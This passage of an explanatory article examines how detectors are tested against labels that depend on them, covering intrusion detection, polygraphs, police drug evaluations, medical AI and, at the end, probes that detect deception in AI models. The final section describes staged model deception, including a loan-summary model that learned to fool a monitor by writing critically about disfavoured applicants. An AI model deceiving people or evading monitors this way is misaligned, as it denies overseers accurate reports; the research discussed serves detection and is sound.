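Massicotte also found four design problems in Snort. Two concerned how Snort handled packets that matched several rules and the order in which it applied the rules. The other two concerned false alarms. Snort's rules matched packets that were not attacks, and Snort usually could not check whether a packet obeyed the higher-level protocols it was supposed to use. Most of the packets he built from the rules broke those protocols, yet Snort reported them as attacks.

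It may seem odd that a test built from a detector's own rules can reveal false alarms, but Massicotte's definition of a good detector explains it. Let Sᵢ be the set of all packets that match rule i, and let A be the set of all packets that belong to known attacks. A good detector with n rules satisfies

S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ = A

A detector can fail to satisfy the equation in two ways. A packet that matches a rule but isn't in A is a false alarm, and a packet in A that matches no rule is a miss. A stimulator that builds packets to trigger rules takes them all from the left-hand side. If someone inspects one of these packets and finds that it isn't an attack, that is evidence that a rule is too broad. But these packets can't reveal a miss, however many the stimulator builds. Even a detector that satisfied the equation exactly could miss attacks that nobody knew about yet.

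Massicotte's example of a broad rule looks for ".printer" in a request to a web server. The rule concerns a weakness in Microsoft's web server software, but many packets that aren't attacks could contain the same text. To find out how common those packets are, a tester would have to count them in ordinary traffic, because their frequency can't be worked out from the rule.

Two later papers bring this work closer to ordinary software engineering. In *Specification-Based Testing of Intrusion Detection Engines Using Logical Expression Testing Criteria*, Massicotte and Labiche (2010) apply established methods for testing logical expressions to detection engines. In *On the Verification and Validation of Signature-Based, Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Massicotte and Labiche (2012) relate the evaluation of a detector's accuracy to the distinction between verification and validation, and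 use that distinction to analyse the tests academics had been running. Massicotte's 2007 experiment is verification, because it compared Snort's behaviour with the behaviour its rules specified.

### When rule coverage passes for attack coverage

The distinction becomes easier to miss as the tools improve. In *How to Test an IDS?* (2018), Erlacher and Dressler present GENESIDS, a tool that generates web requests from rules in Snort's format. It opens a proper connection for each request, which fixes the problem that made Mucus's TCP packets fail. They evaluated it by generating requests from 8,101 rules and running them through Snort with the same rules loaded, assuming that every rule should trigger its alert.

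Erlacher and Dressler offer this as a way to evaluate "attack coverage". They fairly object that recorded network traffic contains few attacks, and that researchers who craft attacks by hand usually produce a handful and copy them many times. Thousands of rules give far more variety, but only in what Snort looks for, so a tester learns nothing from it about attacks that Snort has no rule for. Erlacher and Dressler concede that the rules leave out rare and unknown attacks.

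One GENESIDS example shows how little a test request can have to do with an attack. Brutus, a well-known password cracker, puts its name in the header of its web requests. The Snort rule looks for that name, so GENESIDS writes a request that contains it but doesn't try to guess a password. An alert confirms that the rule can find the word "Brutus" in a header, which is worth checking, as Massicotte's dead rules show, but it doesn't measure how much password cracking Snort would detect.

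GENESIDS is more plausibly a test of coverage if the detector under test has its own rules. A vendor could run the 8,101 requests through a new product to see which ones it fails to flag. As with Net Prowler, the result would still need interpreting, because the product might not flag a request either because it has no rule for it or because it correctly classified the request as harmless.

### Tests built from working attacks

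The Mucus project needed access to other companies' rules, which the vendors had refused to give. Vigna, one of the project's three authors, took a different approach the following year with Robertson and Balzarotti. Their paper, *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits* (2004), started with ten exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a specific weakness in other software. They installed the vulnerable software on real machines and attacked it while two detectors, Snort and a leading commercial product called RealSecure, monitored the network.

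The researchers then checked automatically whether each attack had worked. Some exploits made the target machine send back an agreed message. Others created a file in a known place, and the researchers' program looked for it afterwards. They removed every unsuccessful attempt from the results. This check is independent of both detectors, because whether the file exists does not depend on what Snort or RealSecure looks for.

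The researchers first ran the original exploits, then used a program to generate many variants of each, all intended to work as well as the original.

| | Exploits detected in their original form | Exploits detected in every variant tried |
|---|---|---|
| Snort | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| RealSecure | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The first column looks much like Snort's 949 out of 949, even though these attacks were real and weren't built from the rules. Vigna and colleagues suggest that because vendors are under pressure to release a signature quickly when an attack becomes public, the developer may write one that fits the best-known exploit. All ten exploits were publicly available, and other testers had already used some of them. The rule and the test could then come from the same exploit, and the detector would pass for much the same reason as in a circular test. Using an independent criterion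 to confirm that an attack is real doesn't ensure that it differs from the one the rule's author had in mind.

Testing of each exploit stopped as soon as one variant got past the detector, so the second column does not give a sensitivity of 40% or 10%. The program could generate between about a hundred and several hundred thousand variants of an exploit, and Snort may have caught nearly all the variants of the six exploits that got past it, or hardly any. The result shows that its signatures for those six were incomplete. Vigna and colleagues also warn against ranking the products by these results, since the search didn't cover all the possibilities. They had chosen the exploits partly for how easily they could vary them, and they did not measure false alarms.

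Even so, the variants led to a different verdict from an earlier commercial evaluation by NSS. NSS had tested similar versions of both products, using many of the same kinds of variation by hand, and concluded that both were quite resistant. Vigna and colleagues attribute the difference to automation, which let them try far more combinations. A single miss is enough to show that a signature is incomplete, and a larger search is more likely to find one.

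### Simulated traffic

A detector's false alarms depend on ordinary traffic, so testing it on real attacks doesn't measure them. Organisations rarely share recordings of their network traffic, because these contain private emails and passwords. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried to solve this problem with a large simulation paid for by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory generated both the ordinary traffic and the attacks, and several research groups ran their detectors on the resulting data, which became the field's standard public data set.

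McHugh made the most detailed criticism in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000). The laboratory had said that its traffic resembled that of an Air Force base, but McHugh found no published evidence that detectors would raise false alarms on it at the same rate as on real traffic. Badly written software sends many malformed packets over real networks, and some of these packets look just like attacks. There was no sign that the simulation included them. The simulated traffic was also suspiciously light. McHugh estimated it at a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with "hundreds" of workstations, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits per second.

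The attacks were also unrealistic. The simulation had 114, 34, 99 and 64 attacks in its four main categories, but in practice probes, in which someone scans a network for weaknesses, were by far the most common kind. The overall detection rate depends heavily on this mix. Most attacks also went to a few machines, so a research group could have reduced its false alarms by ignoring the others, though McHugh accused nobody of doing so. He argued that researchers who use an artificial setting have to show that it did not affect the outcome, and that the laboratory had published nothing to show this.

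McHugh had shown that the data could be misleading, but not that it had misled anyone. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested this by building a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It looked at a single byte of each packet that asked to open a connection, and raised an alert if that byte had a value it had never seen in training. They then mixed the simulated traffic with traffic from a real university server and ran the detector again. Some of their results were:

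| Byte that the detector examined | Simulated traffic: attacks found / false alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Sender's address, fourth byte | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Time-to-live counter | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

The best version of the absurd detector found 79 of 177 attacks (45%), which would have made it competitive with the top four systems in the original evaluation. Those systems found 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with a limit of 100 false alarms.

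It worked because the simulated training traffic contained only 29 different outside addresses, so almost any new address was a sign of an attack. Mahoney and Chan's real traffic contained 24,924, and new ones kept appearing. The time-to-live counter, which limits how far a packet can travel, also helped identify attacks. Its value was often one lower in hostile packets than in the rest, probably because the laboratory had generated the attacks and the ordinary traffic on different physical machines.

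The cue got into the examples by accident, and the laboratory didn't write its attacks to suit anyone's detector, so this isn't strictly a circular test. But as with a circular test, new data from the same source doesn't expose the problem. Mahoney and Chan used the first two weeks of traffic to choose promising bytes, then trained the detector on the third week and tested it on the fourth and fifth, which contained many new kinds of attack. The detector still did well because all five weeks came from the same simulator.

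Their remedy has limits. The real traffic came from one university department, and they found 33 suspicious web requests in it by hand, so it wasn't free of attacks. They also ran five serious anomaly detectors on the mixed traffic. The detectors found fewer attacks than they had on the simulation alone, but the reasons for the detections made more sense.

Simulation can also lead a company to choose the wrong detector, as the engineer's stimuli did with the phrase filter. John DeVale, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, warned of this in Network World's *Beware of tests that use simulated data to validate product performance*. He said a detector that would beat its rivals on a real network may test badly because the simulation leaves out the feature it looks for.

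*Evaluating information assurance performance and the impact of data characteristics* (DeVale and Tan, 2010) studies this in an aircraft-tracking system and the command link to a deep-space probe, both simpler than internet traffic. DeVale advises working out which features a detector examines and making sure that the simulation represents them accurately. This advice is sound but hard to carry out. For the phrase filter, it would mean putting the cue into the right share of misleading transcripts and the right share of the others. An engineer who knew those two shares could calculate the filter's performance without a simulation, and if the engineer guessed them, the score would reflect the guess.

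Researchers still use simulated anomalies where real ones are scarce. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) compares 14 detectors on simulated industrial faults. Simulation let the researchers vary the share of faults in the training data from 0.05% to 20% and test every detector on 40,000 items, which would be difficult with real faults. They found that the best detector depended strongly on the number of faulty examples in the training data, and that adding healthy examples made little difference in most cases. All the simulated faults follow one geometric pattern, based on a sphere, in either two or ten dimensions. The comparison helps show how detectors cope with a shortage of examples, but a different detector might work best in a factory whose faults form a different pattern.

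## What happens when the labels depend on the detector?

Testing a detector on real cases avoids the doubts about simulated ones, but someone has to choose and label the real cases, and the detector under test can influence both steps.

### Incorporation bias

Incorporation bias occurs when a test's own result is part of the criterion used to judge it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of X-rays and CT scans for finding faults in shunts, the tubes that drain excess fluid from the brain. The criterion, or reference standard, was whether neurosurgeons decided to operate on the shunt. The surgeons looked at the images before deciding, so an image that wrongly suggested a fault could lead to an operation and then count as correct. The researchers had no independent criterion and acknowledged that their estimate of sensitivity might be too high.

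In the earlier example, the phrase filter flagged 20 of 50 misleading transcripts and 19 of 950 others, so its sensitivity was 40% and its false-alarm rate was 2%. Suppose annotators can see which transcripts the filter flagged, copy its result half the time, and judge correctly the other half. On average, they will label as misleading all 20 transcripts that the filter rightly flagged, 9.5 of the 19 it wrongly flagged, and 15 of the 30 it missed. The measured sensitivity rises from 40% to 66% (29.5/44.5), and the measured false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 1% (9.5/955.5). If the annotators always copied the filter, the measured sensitivity would be 100% and the measured false-alarm rate 0%.

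Medical researchers call it verification bias when a detector's result determines which cases get checked against the criterion. The reviewer who saw only the filter's 39 flagged transcripts would measure a sensitivity of 20/20 and a false-alarm rate of 19/19. Both rates are useless because leaving out the unflagged transcripts forces them to 100%.

### Police drug evaluations

In the United States, police officers called Drug Recognition Experts examine suspects and give an opinion on whether drugs impaired their driving. Prosecutors use these opinions in criminal trials. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) examines the three studies that American courts most often hear as evidence of the method's accuracy. Kane calls them Bigelow, Compton and Adler.

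The evaluation begins when a driver fails a standard sobriety test, which the police treat as proof of impairment. A breath test then finds too little alcohol to explain the failure. The expert rules out a medical cause and names a category of drug, partly based on a physical examination. If a laboratory finds a drug of that category in the driver's blood or urine, this supposedly confirms that the drug impaired the driver.

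Laboratory tests can show that a driver took a drug, but not that it was still having an effect, because traces can remain for hours or days after the effects wear off, as Compton admitted in the report. None of the three studies measured anyone's driving or their physical or mental impairment. Their evidence of impairment was the failed sobriety test, which was also part of the evaluation under study, and Kane identifies this as incorporation bias.

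A clumsy driver who smoked cannabis the day before might fail the sobriety test even though he is sober. If the expert then names cannabis and the laboratory finds a trace of it, the study records a correct detection. None of the three studies accounted for possible false alarms from the sobriety test.

An expert can also name the right drug without detecting any impairment, for example by asking the driver what he has taken. Adler's study recorded 434 admissions of drug use and 682 drug predictions. Kane calculates that if officers predicted a drug every time a driver admitted to one, 64% of the predictions followed an admission.

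The choice of cases caused further problems. Compton reported that when the experts said a driver had taken drugs, they were right 94% of the time. But other officers had already arrested all 173 drivers in the study on suspicion of driving on drugs, and 94% of the drivers had drugs in their blood. The experts said every driver had taken something, so they were bound to be right 94% of the time. Kane points out that an officer who accused these drivers by flipping a coin would have been right just as often.

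Bigelow's laboratory study had a better criterion, because the researchers knew which drug each volunteer had received. However, they told the officers which categories of drug to expect. They also excluded volunteers who failed the sobriety test at a first screening, the people most likely to cause false alarms.

Kane's criticisms don't show that the evaluations are inaccurate. The experts may be good at recognising some drugs. In Compton's figures, their sensitivity was 91% for PCP, though only 19% for cocaine. But a court can't learn from any of the three studies how often an expert would accuse a sober driver.

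### Confessions and the polygraph

The polygraph literature contains a longer argument about the same kind of problem. *Forensic "Lie Detection"* (Iacono, 2001) describes the test that police use most often. An examiner records a suspect's sweating, blood pressure and breathing while asking questions about the crime ("Did you stab John?") and vaguer control questions ("Have you ever hurt someone to get revenge?"). A suspect who reacts more strongly to the questions about the crime fails.

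To measure the test's accuracy, researchers need to know who was lying. In a laboratory they can tell volunteers to commit a mock crime, but the volunteers have little to lose if they fail the test. In studies of real investigations, researchers have usually relied on confessions.

Suppose police test 100 guilty suspects with a worthless polygraph that fails half of them at random. They interrogate the 50 who failed, and 20 confess. The 50 who passed go home, and none of them confesses. Researchers later collect every case in which a confession established guilt. All 20 of those suspects failed the test, so the researchers report a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 50%.

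The same process can hide false alarms. An innocent suspect who fails will rarely confess, so the mistake usually stays undiscovered. Iacono describes police testing the suspects in a case one after another until someone fails. If that person is guilty and confesses, the confession clears everyone who passed earlier, and the polygraph was right about everyone tested. If that person is innocent and doesn't confess, the case never enters the study.

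Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, object that Iacono misdescribes American practice. Investigators, not polygraph examiners, normally decide whom to test, and they may keep testing after one suspect fails because a crime can have several culprits. This objection weakens Iacono's account of how innocent suspects get into the studies, but it doesn't affect the example with 100 guilty suspects. That example requires only that interrogations follow failed tests, which Krapohl and colleagues agree is standard practice.

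Researchers usually have the charts rescored by a second examiner who knows nothing about the case. This removes the influence of the first examiner's suspicions, but Iacono argues that it can't undo the selection. When he and Christopher Patrick had 267 charts rescored, the reliability between scorers was 0.93. The second examiner will therefore mostly repeat the first one's verdicts, and the choice of cases has already removed the wrong verdicts. Rescoring would show that a coin flip was inaccurate, but a test that reliably measured nervousness would still look accurate, even if innocent suspects were as nervous as guilty ones.

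### How large the bias could be

The National Research Council committee gave a less extreme example, in which some people who pass also confess. Of 300 guilty suspects, 200 fail and 100 pass. Police get confessions from 30% of those who fail and 10% of those who pass, or 60 and 10 people respectively. A study of these 70 confessed cases would report a sensitivity of 86% (60/70), when the true figure is 67% (200/300).

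The calculation is simpler in odds. Let s be the true sensitivity, m the measured sensitivity, and r the number of times likelier a guilty suspect is to enter the study after failing than after passing. Then

m / (1 − m) = r × s / (1 − s)

In the committee's example, the true odds are 2 to 1 and r is 3, so the measured odds are 6 to 1, a sensitivity of 86%. The formula also works backwards, so a reported sensitivity of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, is consistent with a true sensitivity of 90% if r is 1, 75% if r is 3, and 50% if r is 9. The published studies don't give enough information to estimate r. The committee found that researchers generally hadn't recorded whether a confession came during the polygraph examination or because of it, or whether the result had redirected the investigation.

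Only seven sets of field data met the National Research Council's minimum standards. Their median accuracy was 0.89 on an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 for 52 sets of laboratory data. In laboratory studies, researchers assign who is guilty, so the results don't depend on confessions. The committee concluded that the polygraph does better than chance under controlled conditions with people who haven't learned to beat it, so the example of a worthless polygraph is hypothetical. But the committee also thought the accuracy found in both kinds of study most likely overstates what police achieve in real investigations.

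Patrick and Iacono tried to avoid the bias in a study with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They chose cases in which the polygraph had not produced a confession, then searched the files for confessions that came later by other means. The polygraph was right about only 57% of the suspects whom these confessions cleared. Iacono says they could not estimate its accuracy for guilty suspects, because once someone had failed the test, the police generally stopped looking for evidence.

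Even the 57% is open to dispute. Krapohl and colleagues describe a suspect who denied stealing a diamond ring, failed a polygraph test, and then admitted that he had sold the ring after his brother stole it. According to the polygraph researcher Charles Honts, Patrick and Iacono counted this as a false alarm because the man was not the thief. Honts argued that the polygraph had correctly detected an intention to deceive. They disagree about what the test is supposed to detect, so more evidence about the ring would not settle the dispute.

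### The Army study

Krapohl and colleagues also tested the objection with data. Two of them worked at the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, and the third had run the FBI's polygraph unit. They reasoned that if confessions select the easy cases, guilty people who confess should have more deceptive-looking charts than guilty people who don't. They used US Army criminal investigation cases in which a confession or other evidence had established guilt. Software scored the charts so that examiners' expectations could not affect the results.

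The average scores of the three guilty groups did not differ significantly. The test statistics in the paper also imply the following detection rates, with inconclusive charts counted as misses:

| Evidence of guilt | Suspects | Detected by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Confession only | 149 | 108 (72%) |
| Confession and forensic evidence | 28 | 27 (96%) |
| Other evidence, no confession | 61 | 47 (77%) |

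In the first two rows combined, the software detected 76% of those who confessed and 77% of those who did not. With samples of this size, a true difference of around 12 percentage points in either direction is still plausible.

This is reasonable evidence against one version of the objection, that confessions come mainly from people whose charts are unusually clear. Some of the 61 were caught by evidence such as urine tests and surveillance tapes. The Army also ran its polygraph examinations alongside the rest of the investigation, so that evidence depended less on the polygraph than it would elsewhere.

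The more serious version of the problem is that investigators may keep looking for evidence against suspects who fail and lose interest in those who pass, including the guilty. The 61 would then consist mostly of people who had failed, just like the confessors, so the two groups' charts would look alike and the sensitivity would be too high for both. Krapohl and colleagues set aside the original examiners' verdicts, so their comparison can't rule this out. The Army gave 3,349 polygraph examinations in criminal cases during the period, and 884 ended in a pass. Nobody can calculate the polygraph's sensitivity without knowing how many of those 884 people were lying.

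The software missed 41 of the 149 people in the first row, but the original examiners may well have given many of those 41 a failing result, since this scoring method had agreed with human scorers on only 69% of verdicts in an earlier study. The misses are therefore weak evidence that plenty of people confess after passing.

An earlier Secret Service study, which Krapohl and colleagues cite in support, has a similar weakness. It found that suspects who confessed had scored about 20% more deceptive than unconfirmed guilty cases. Krapohl and colleagues consider the difference trivial because the unconfirmed cases were far past the threshold for failing. But the study classed those cases as guilty because examiners had judged them deceptive, so the comparison left out guilty people who passed.

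Krapohl and colleagues limit their conclusion to agencies that work like the Army's and accept that confessions remain "a potential source of contamination" in poorly controlled studies. Their data are some evidence that the bias is smaller than Iacono suggests, but they don't resolve his point about undetected misses.

### When the inputs contain the label

In machine learning, a detector's inputs can include the measurements used to define the label, as they did in the sepsis models described earlier. A researcher who downloads a data set without knowing where its labels came from can't detect this fault from a high score, so Hagmann and Riezler devised a circularity test.

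The test uses a generalized additive model, which in its simplest form predicts a label by adding up one curve for each input:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each curve can take almost any shape, and a researcher can plot it to see what its input contributes. The first step is to fit such a model to every combination of inputs and find the simplest one that explains nearly all the variation in the labels. Hagmann and Riezler measure the share of variation explained with D², which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a model that reproduces every label. The second step is to fit a model with all the inputs and check whether the curves for those left out of the simplest model are flat at zero, as they should be if the remaining inputs determine the label exactly.

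Hagmann and Riezler tried this on data from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim. The liver part of the sepsis score runs from 0 to 4 and depends only on bilirubin, a substance in the blood, with cut-offs at 1.2, 1.9, 5.9 and 11.9. Four other measurements together explained 26% of the variation in the liver score. Bilirubin alone explained 100%, and adding it to the model flattened the curves for the other four measurements.

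The test can also be applied to a finished model whose training data are unavailable, with the model's predictions in place of the labels. A neural network given 45 clinical measurements predicted 98.1% of liver scores correctly on test data. Bilirubin alone accounted for 99% of the variation in its predictions, so the network had essentially learned the four cut-offs.

The result was less clear for the kidney score, which depends on both creatinine and urine output. The best simple model of the labels reached a D² of 95%. Most patients with dangerously high creatinine also had dangerously low urine output, so few cases could separate the two. Deciding whether a D² is close enough to 100% therefore takes some judgement.

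An experiment on patent searches shows how much a circular input can inflate a score. The task was to find earlier patents relevant to a new application. The labels counted a patent as relevant if the applicant or an examiner had cited it, or if it covered the same invention in another country. Hagmann and Riezler scored two networks by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct:

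| Network | F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the citation data | 100% |
| Trained with the citation data, tested with it set to zero | 0% |
| Trained and tested without the citation data | 75.9% |

The network with the perfect score is useless to an applicant who doesn't yet know which patents to cite, but the one that scored 75.9% could still help because it had learned to compare the patents' texts.

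The circularity test can show that a few inputs determine the label, but not that this is a fault. A blood test that perfectly predicted an independent diagnosis would produce the same pattern, so someone still has to find out how the labels arose. The circularity test is also designed for exact rules, so it would be much less likely to detect circularity in the shunt study, where surgeons looked at the images but also used their own judgement.

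Hagmann and Riezler suggest using experts' judgements as labels instead of a fixed rule. In one sepsis project, doctors recorded every day whether they thought each patient had sepsis. Their judgements agreed only weakly with the rule-based labels (kappa 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply applying the rule, but it doesn't show which was right more often.

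### Three properties of a criterion

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI systems that detect apical periodontitis, inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, on dental X-rays and three-dimensional scans. It distinguishes three properties that a criterion needs.

| Property | Question | Example of a criterion that falls short |
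|---|---|---|
| Reference independence | Did the labeller work without the data that the detector used? | A dentist's reading of the same X-ray |
| Reference accuracy | How closely does the criterion match the truth? | A reading of a single digital X-ray, which found 27% of the diseased roots in a study of human cadavers |
| Construct validity | Is the labelled condition the one that the detector claims to find? | A dark patch on an X-ray, which can also be a tumour or an unrelated cyst |

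A criterion can have one of these properties and lack another. A specialist who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the X-ray provides an independent label, but such scans still missed 11% of the diseased roots in the cadaver study. In the police studies, the blood test was independent of the expert's opinion about drugs but lacked construct validity as a criterion for impaired driving. None of the three properties covers the choice of cases. Even if confessions were a reliable sign of guilt, the polygraph studies would still be biased, because people who passed rarely had the chance to confess.

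Alkhattab and Bokhary found 44 studies of AI systems for this disease. In 33, the label was a human reading of the same image the AI received, and in another the source of the label was unclear. Only six had an independent label suited to detecting current disease. These counts may not represent the whole field. They screened the studies in a single pass with help from an AI model, though they checked each criterion's classification against the study's wording.

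They found no evidence that an AI's output had influenced the labels in any of these studies, so the problem is correlated errors rather than incorporation bias in the strict sense. The AI and the dentist look at the same image. If it doesn't show a lesion, both will probably miss it, and the study will record their agreement as a correct result. Hiding the AI's output from the dentist prevents incorporation bias but not correlated errors. Removing those requires a labeller who has information that the AI didn't have.

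Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate what could follow if an AI simply imitates its human labellers. The formula has the same form as the one for the phrase filter, with the dentist's label in place of the cue. If the AI flags 90% of the cases that dentists label as diseased and 2% of the rest, and the dentists find 27% of real disease, the AI's real sensitivity is

0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.258

A study that used the dentists' labels would report a sensitivity of 90%, although the AI would find about 26% of the disease. These figures are hypothetical. An AI might notice signs that dentists overlook, which would raise its real sensitivity above 26%. If the AI's errors were independent of the dentists' errors, the reported figure would even be too low. A study that uses only same-image labels can't distinguish between these possibilities.

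Researchers have tested one commercial family of products against both kinds of criterion. Its sensitivity was 92.3% on 60 teeth when judged against two people's reading of the same X-rays, and 47.9% on 339 teeth when judged against three-dimensional scans read by two specialists who had not seen the AI's results. The studies also differed in their patients and methods, so the criterion may explain only part of the gap. In the second study, clinicians reading the X-rays had a sensitivity of 65.3%. The first study could not have shown whether clinicians did better or worse than the AI, because it treated the human readings as correct by definition.

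## Can deception detectors for AI models be tested on deception that researchers staged?

Most tests of deception detectors use staged examples, because researchers cannot check whether an AI model deceived someone on its own initiative the way they can check a dentist's label against the tooth itself. They tell or pressure a model to say false things, or they train a hidden behaviour into it. Both methods produce examples of deception whenever researchers need them, but the staging can add a cue that deception in real use would lack.

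### How a detector reads a model

Some detectors read only the text that a model produces. The phrase filter is one, and a more capable version gives the transcript to a second AI model and asks whether the first one lied. Other detectors question the model afterwards. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested one that asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the conversation and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no.

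Other detectors read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of them. A linear probe takes one such list, h₁ to hₙ, and calculates a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The probe flags the text if the score, often averaged over many tokens, is above a threshold. To find the weights, researchers collect activations from examples labelled honest or deceptive. In the simplest method, each weight is the corresponding activation's average over the deceptive examples minus its average over the honest ones. The weights therefore reflect any consistent difference between the two sets, even if it is unrelated to deception.

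### Telling a model to lie

According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard training data for these probes are instruction pairs, in which the same statement appears once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. The obvious cue here is the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how closely the label "the instruction was deceptive" matches the label "the model lied" when the two instructions are equally common:

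agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Suppose a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 90% of the time when told to deceive. If half the examples use each instruction, a probe that recognised only the instruction would be right about lying ½ × (0.95 + 0.90) = 92.5% of the time. If the model always obeys, the label for the instruction matches the label for lying in every example, so nobody can use those examples to tell a lie detector from an instruction detector.

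*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found probes that behaved like instruction detectors, responding to the deceptive prompt whether or not the model went on to deceive. The paper suggests that such a probe could still alert an operator to deceptive instructions. That would be useful if a malicious user gave the instructions, but a model that deceives on its own initiative may have no such instructions.

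The wording of the instructions also matters a lot. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that the choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well their probes performed. They conclude that instruction pairs capture an intent to deceive, not the content of particular lies. But the percentage alone could also mean that each probe learns something about its own prompt.

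One way to check is to train a probe on instructed lies and test it on lies that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in 2025 with scenarios such as insider trading. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. That is still far better than chance, but researchers had also staged these scenarios and given the model a part to play.

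### Giving a model a part to play

A fictional role is another cue that staging can add. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) studied this cue by asking three models yes-or-no factual questions. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers reviewed the resulting 8,916 responses by hand.

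In these data, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) predicts the label perfectly, because every false answer comes after a character's prompt. The researchers made a second version in which both true and false answers come after the character's prompt, so a probe that relied on recognising the prompt could not tell them apart. Many of the eight existing probes they tested did badly, particularly on the second version.

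They then built three more tests, each of which reverses a link that normally holds between truth and something else:

| What normally goes with truth | How the test reverses the link |
|---|---|
| The model is likely to give the answer | Examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the false answer becomes the likelier one |
| The character believes the answer | The prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so |
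| The answer follows instructions | The prompt asks for square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them |

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new probe by the same researchers passed all three. Its training data included answers that conflict with instructions, so the other two tests are better evidence than the square-bracket test, which partly checks whether the probe learned what the researchers set out to teach it.

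Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. They reason that a user sees the same false content either way. But someone who thinks an actor isn't lying would relabel those answers as honest, and a probe that didn't flag them would then be correct. Relabeling could therefore change the probe's score even if the probe and the transcripts stayed the same.

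### Fiction, arithmetic and the word "no"

Hard negatives for a lie detector include text that the model made up without trying to mislead anyone. An experiment with Mistral-7B, a small open model, tested a probe trained on pairs of facts and lies against several kinds of hard negatives. The probe was good at distinguishing lies the model was asked to tell from facts it was asked to state. But it also flagged as lies the answers the model invented to questions about things that don't exist, such as the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion".

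But the probe also fired on short stories and on correct answers to coding and arithmetic questions. It did not fire when the model answered how many dollars remain if someone has ten and spends three, but it did when an invented word replaced "dollars" in the same question. It also tended to fire on the answer "no", whatever the question, and rarely fired on statements of opinion. The experimenter guessed that it responded to anything other than the recall of a familiar fact.

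Adding stories to the training data as examples of honest text stopped the false alarms on fiction but not on reasoning questions. The prompt sets were small (20 for fiction and 20 for factual writing), and the pattern varied from model to model, so the exact rates don't matter much.

### Whether the staged cases are deception at all

Even when researchers control for instructions and roles, the examples they label as deceptive may not be. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some goal. To label a transcript as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding this out.

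One difficulty is that deception can look planned when it isn't. A stick insect misleads birds without intending anything. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, and it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A harder case is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing that way. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the monitor can be expected to believe.

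Another obstacle is that a model may be role-playing rather than trying to deceive. In MASK, a public benchmark of honesty, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a reassuring lie and added stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice. MASK labels this reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was deceiving anybody. They asked several models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use, and the larger, newer models found most of them unconvincing. Because a yes-or-no question might have made the models suspicious, the researchers also asked Gemini what job the person who wrote each prompt probably had. It often answered that the person was an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

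The insider-trading scenario has the same weakness, because its prompt tells the model that it is a trading bot called Alpha. In another test, the user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. A wrong letter counts as deception. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often picked a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. These wrong answers were apparently refusals that still followed the format instruction.

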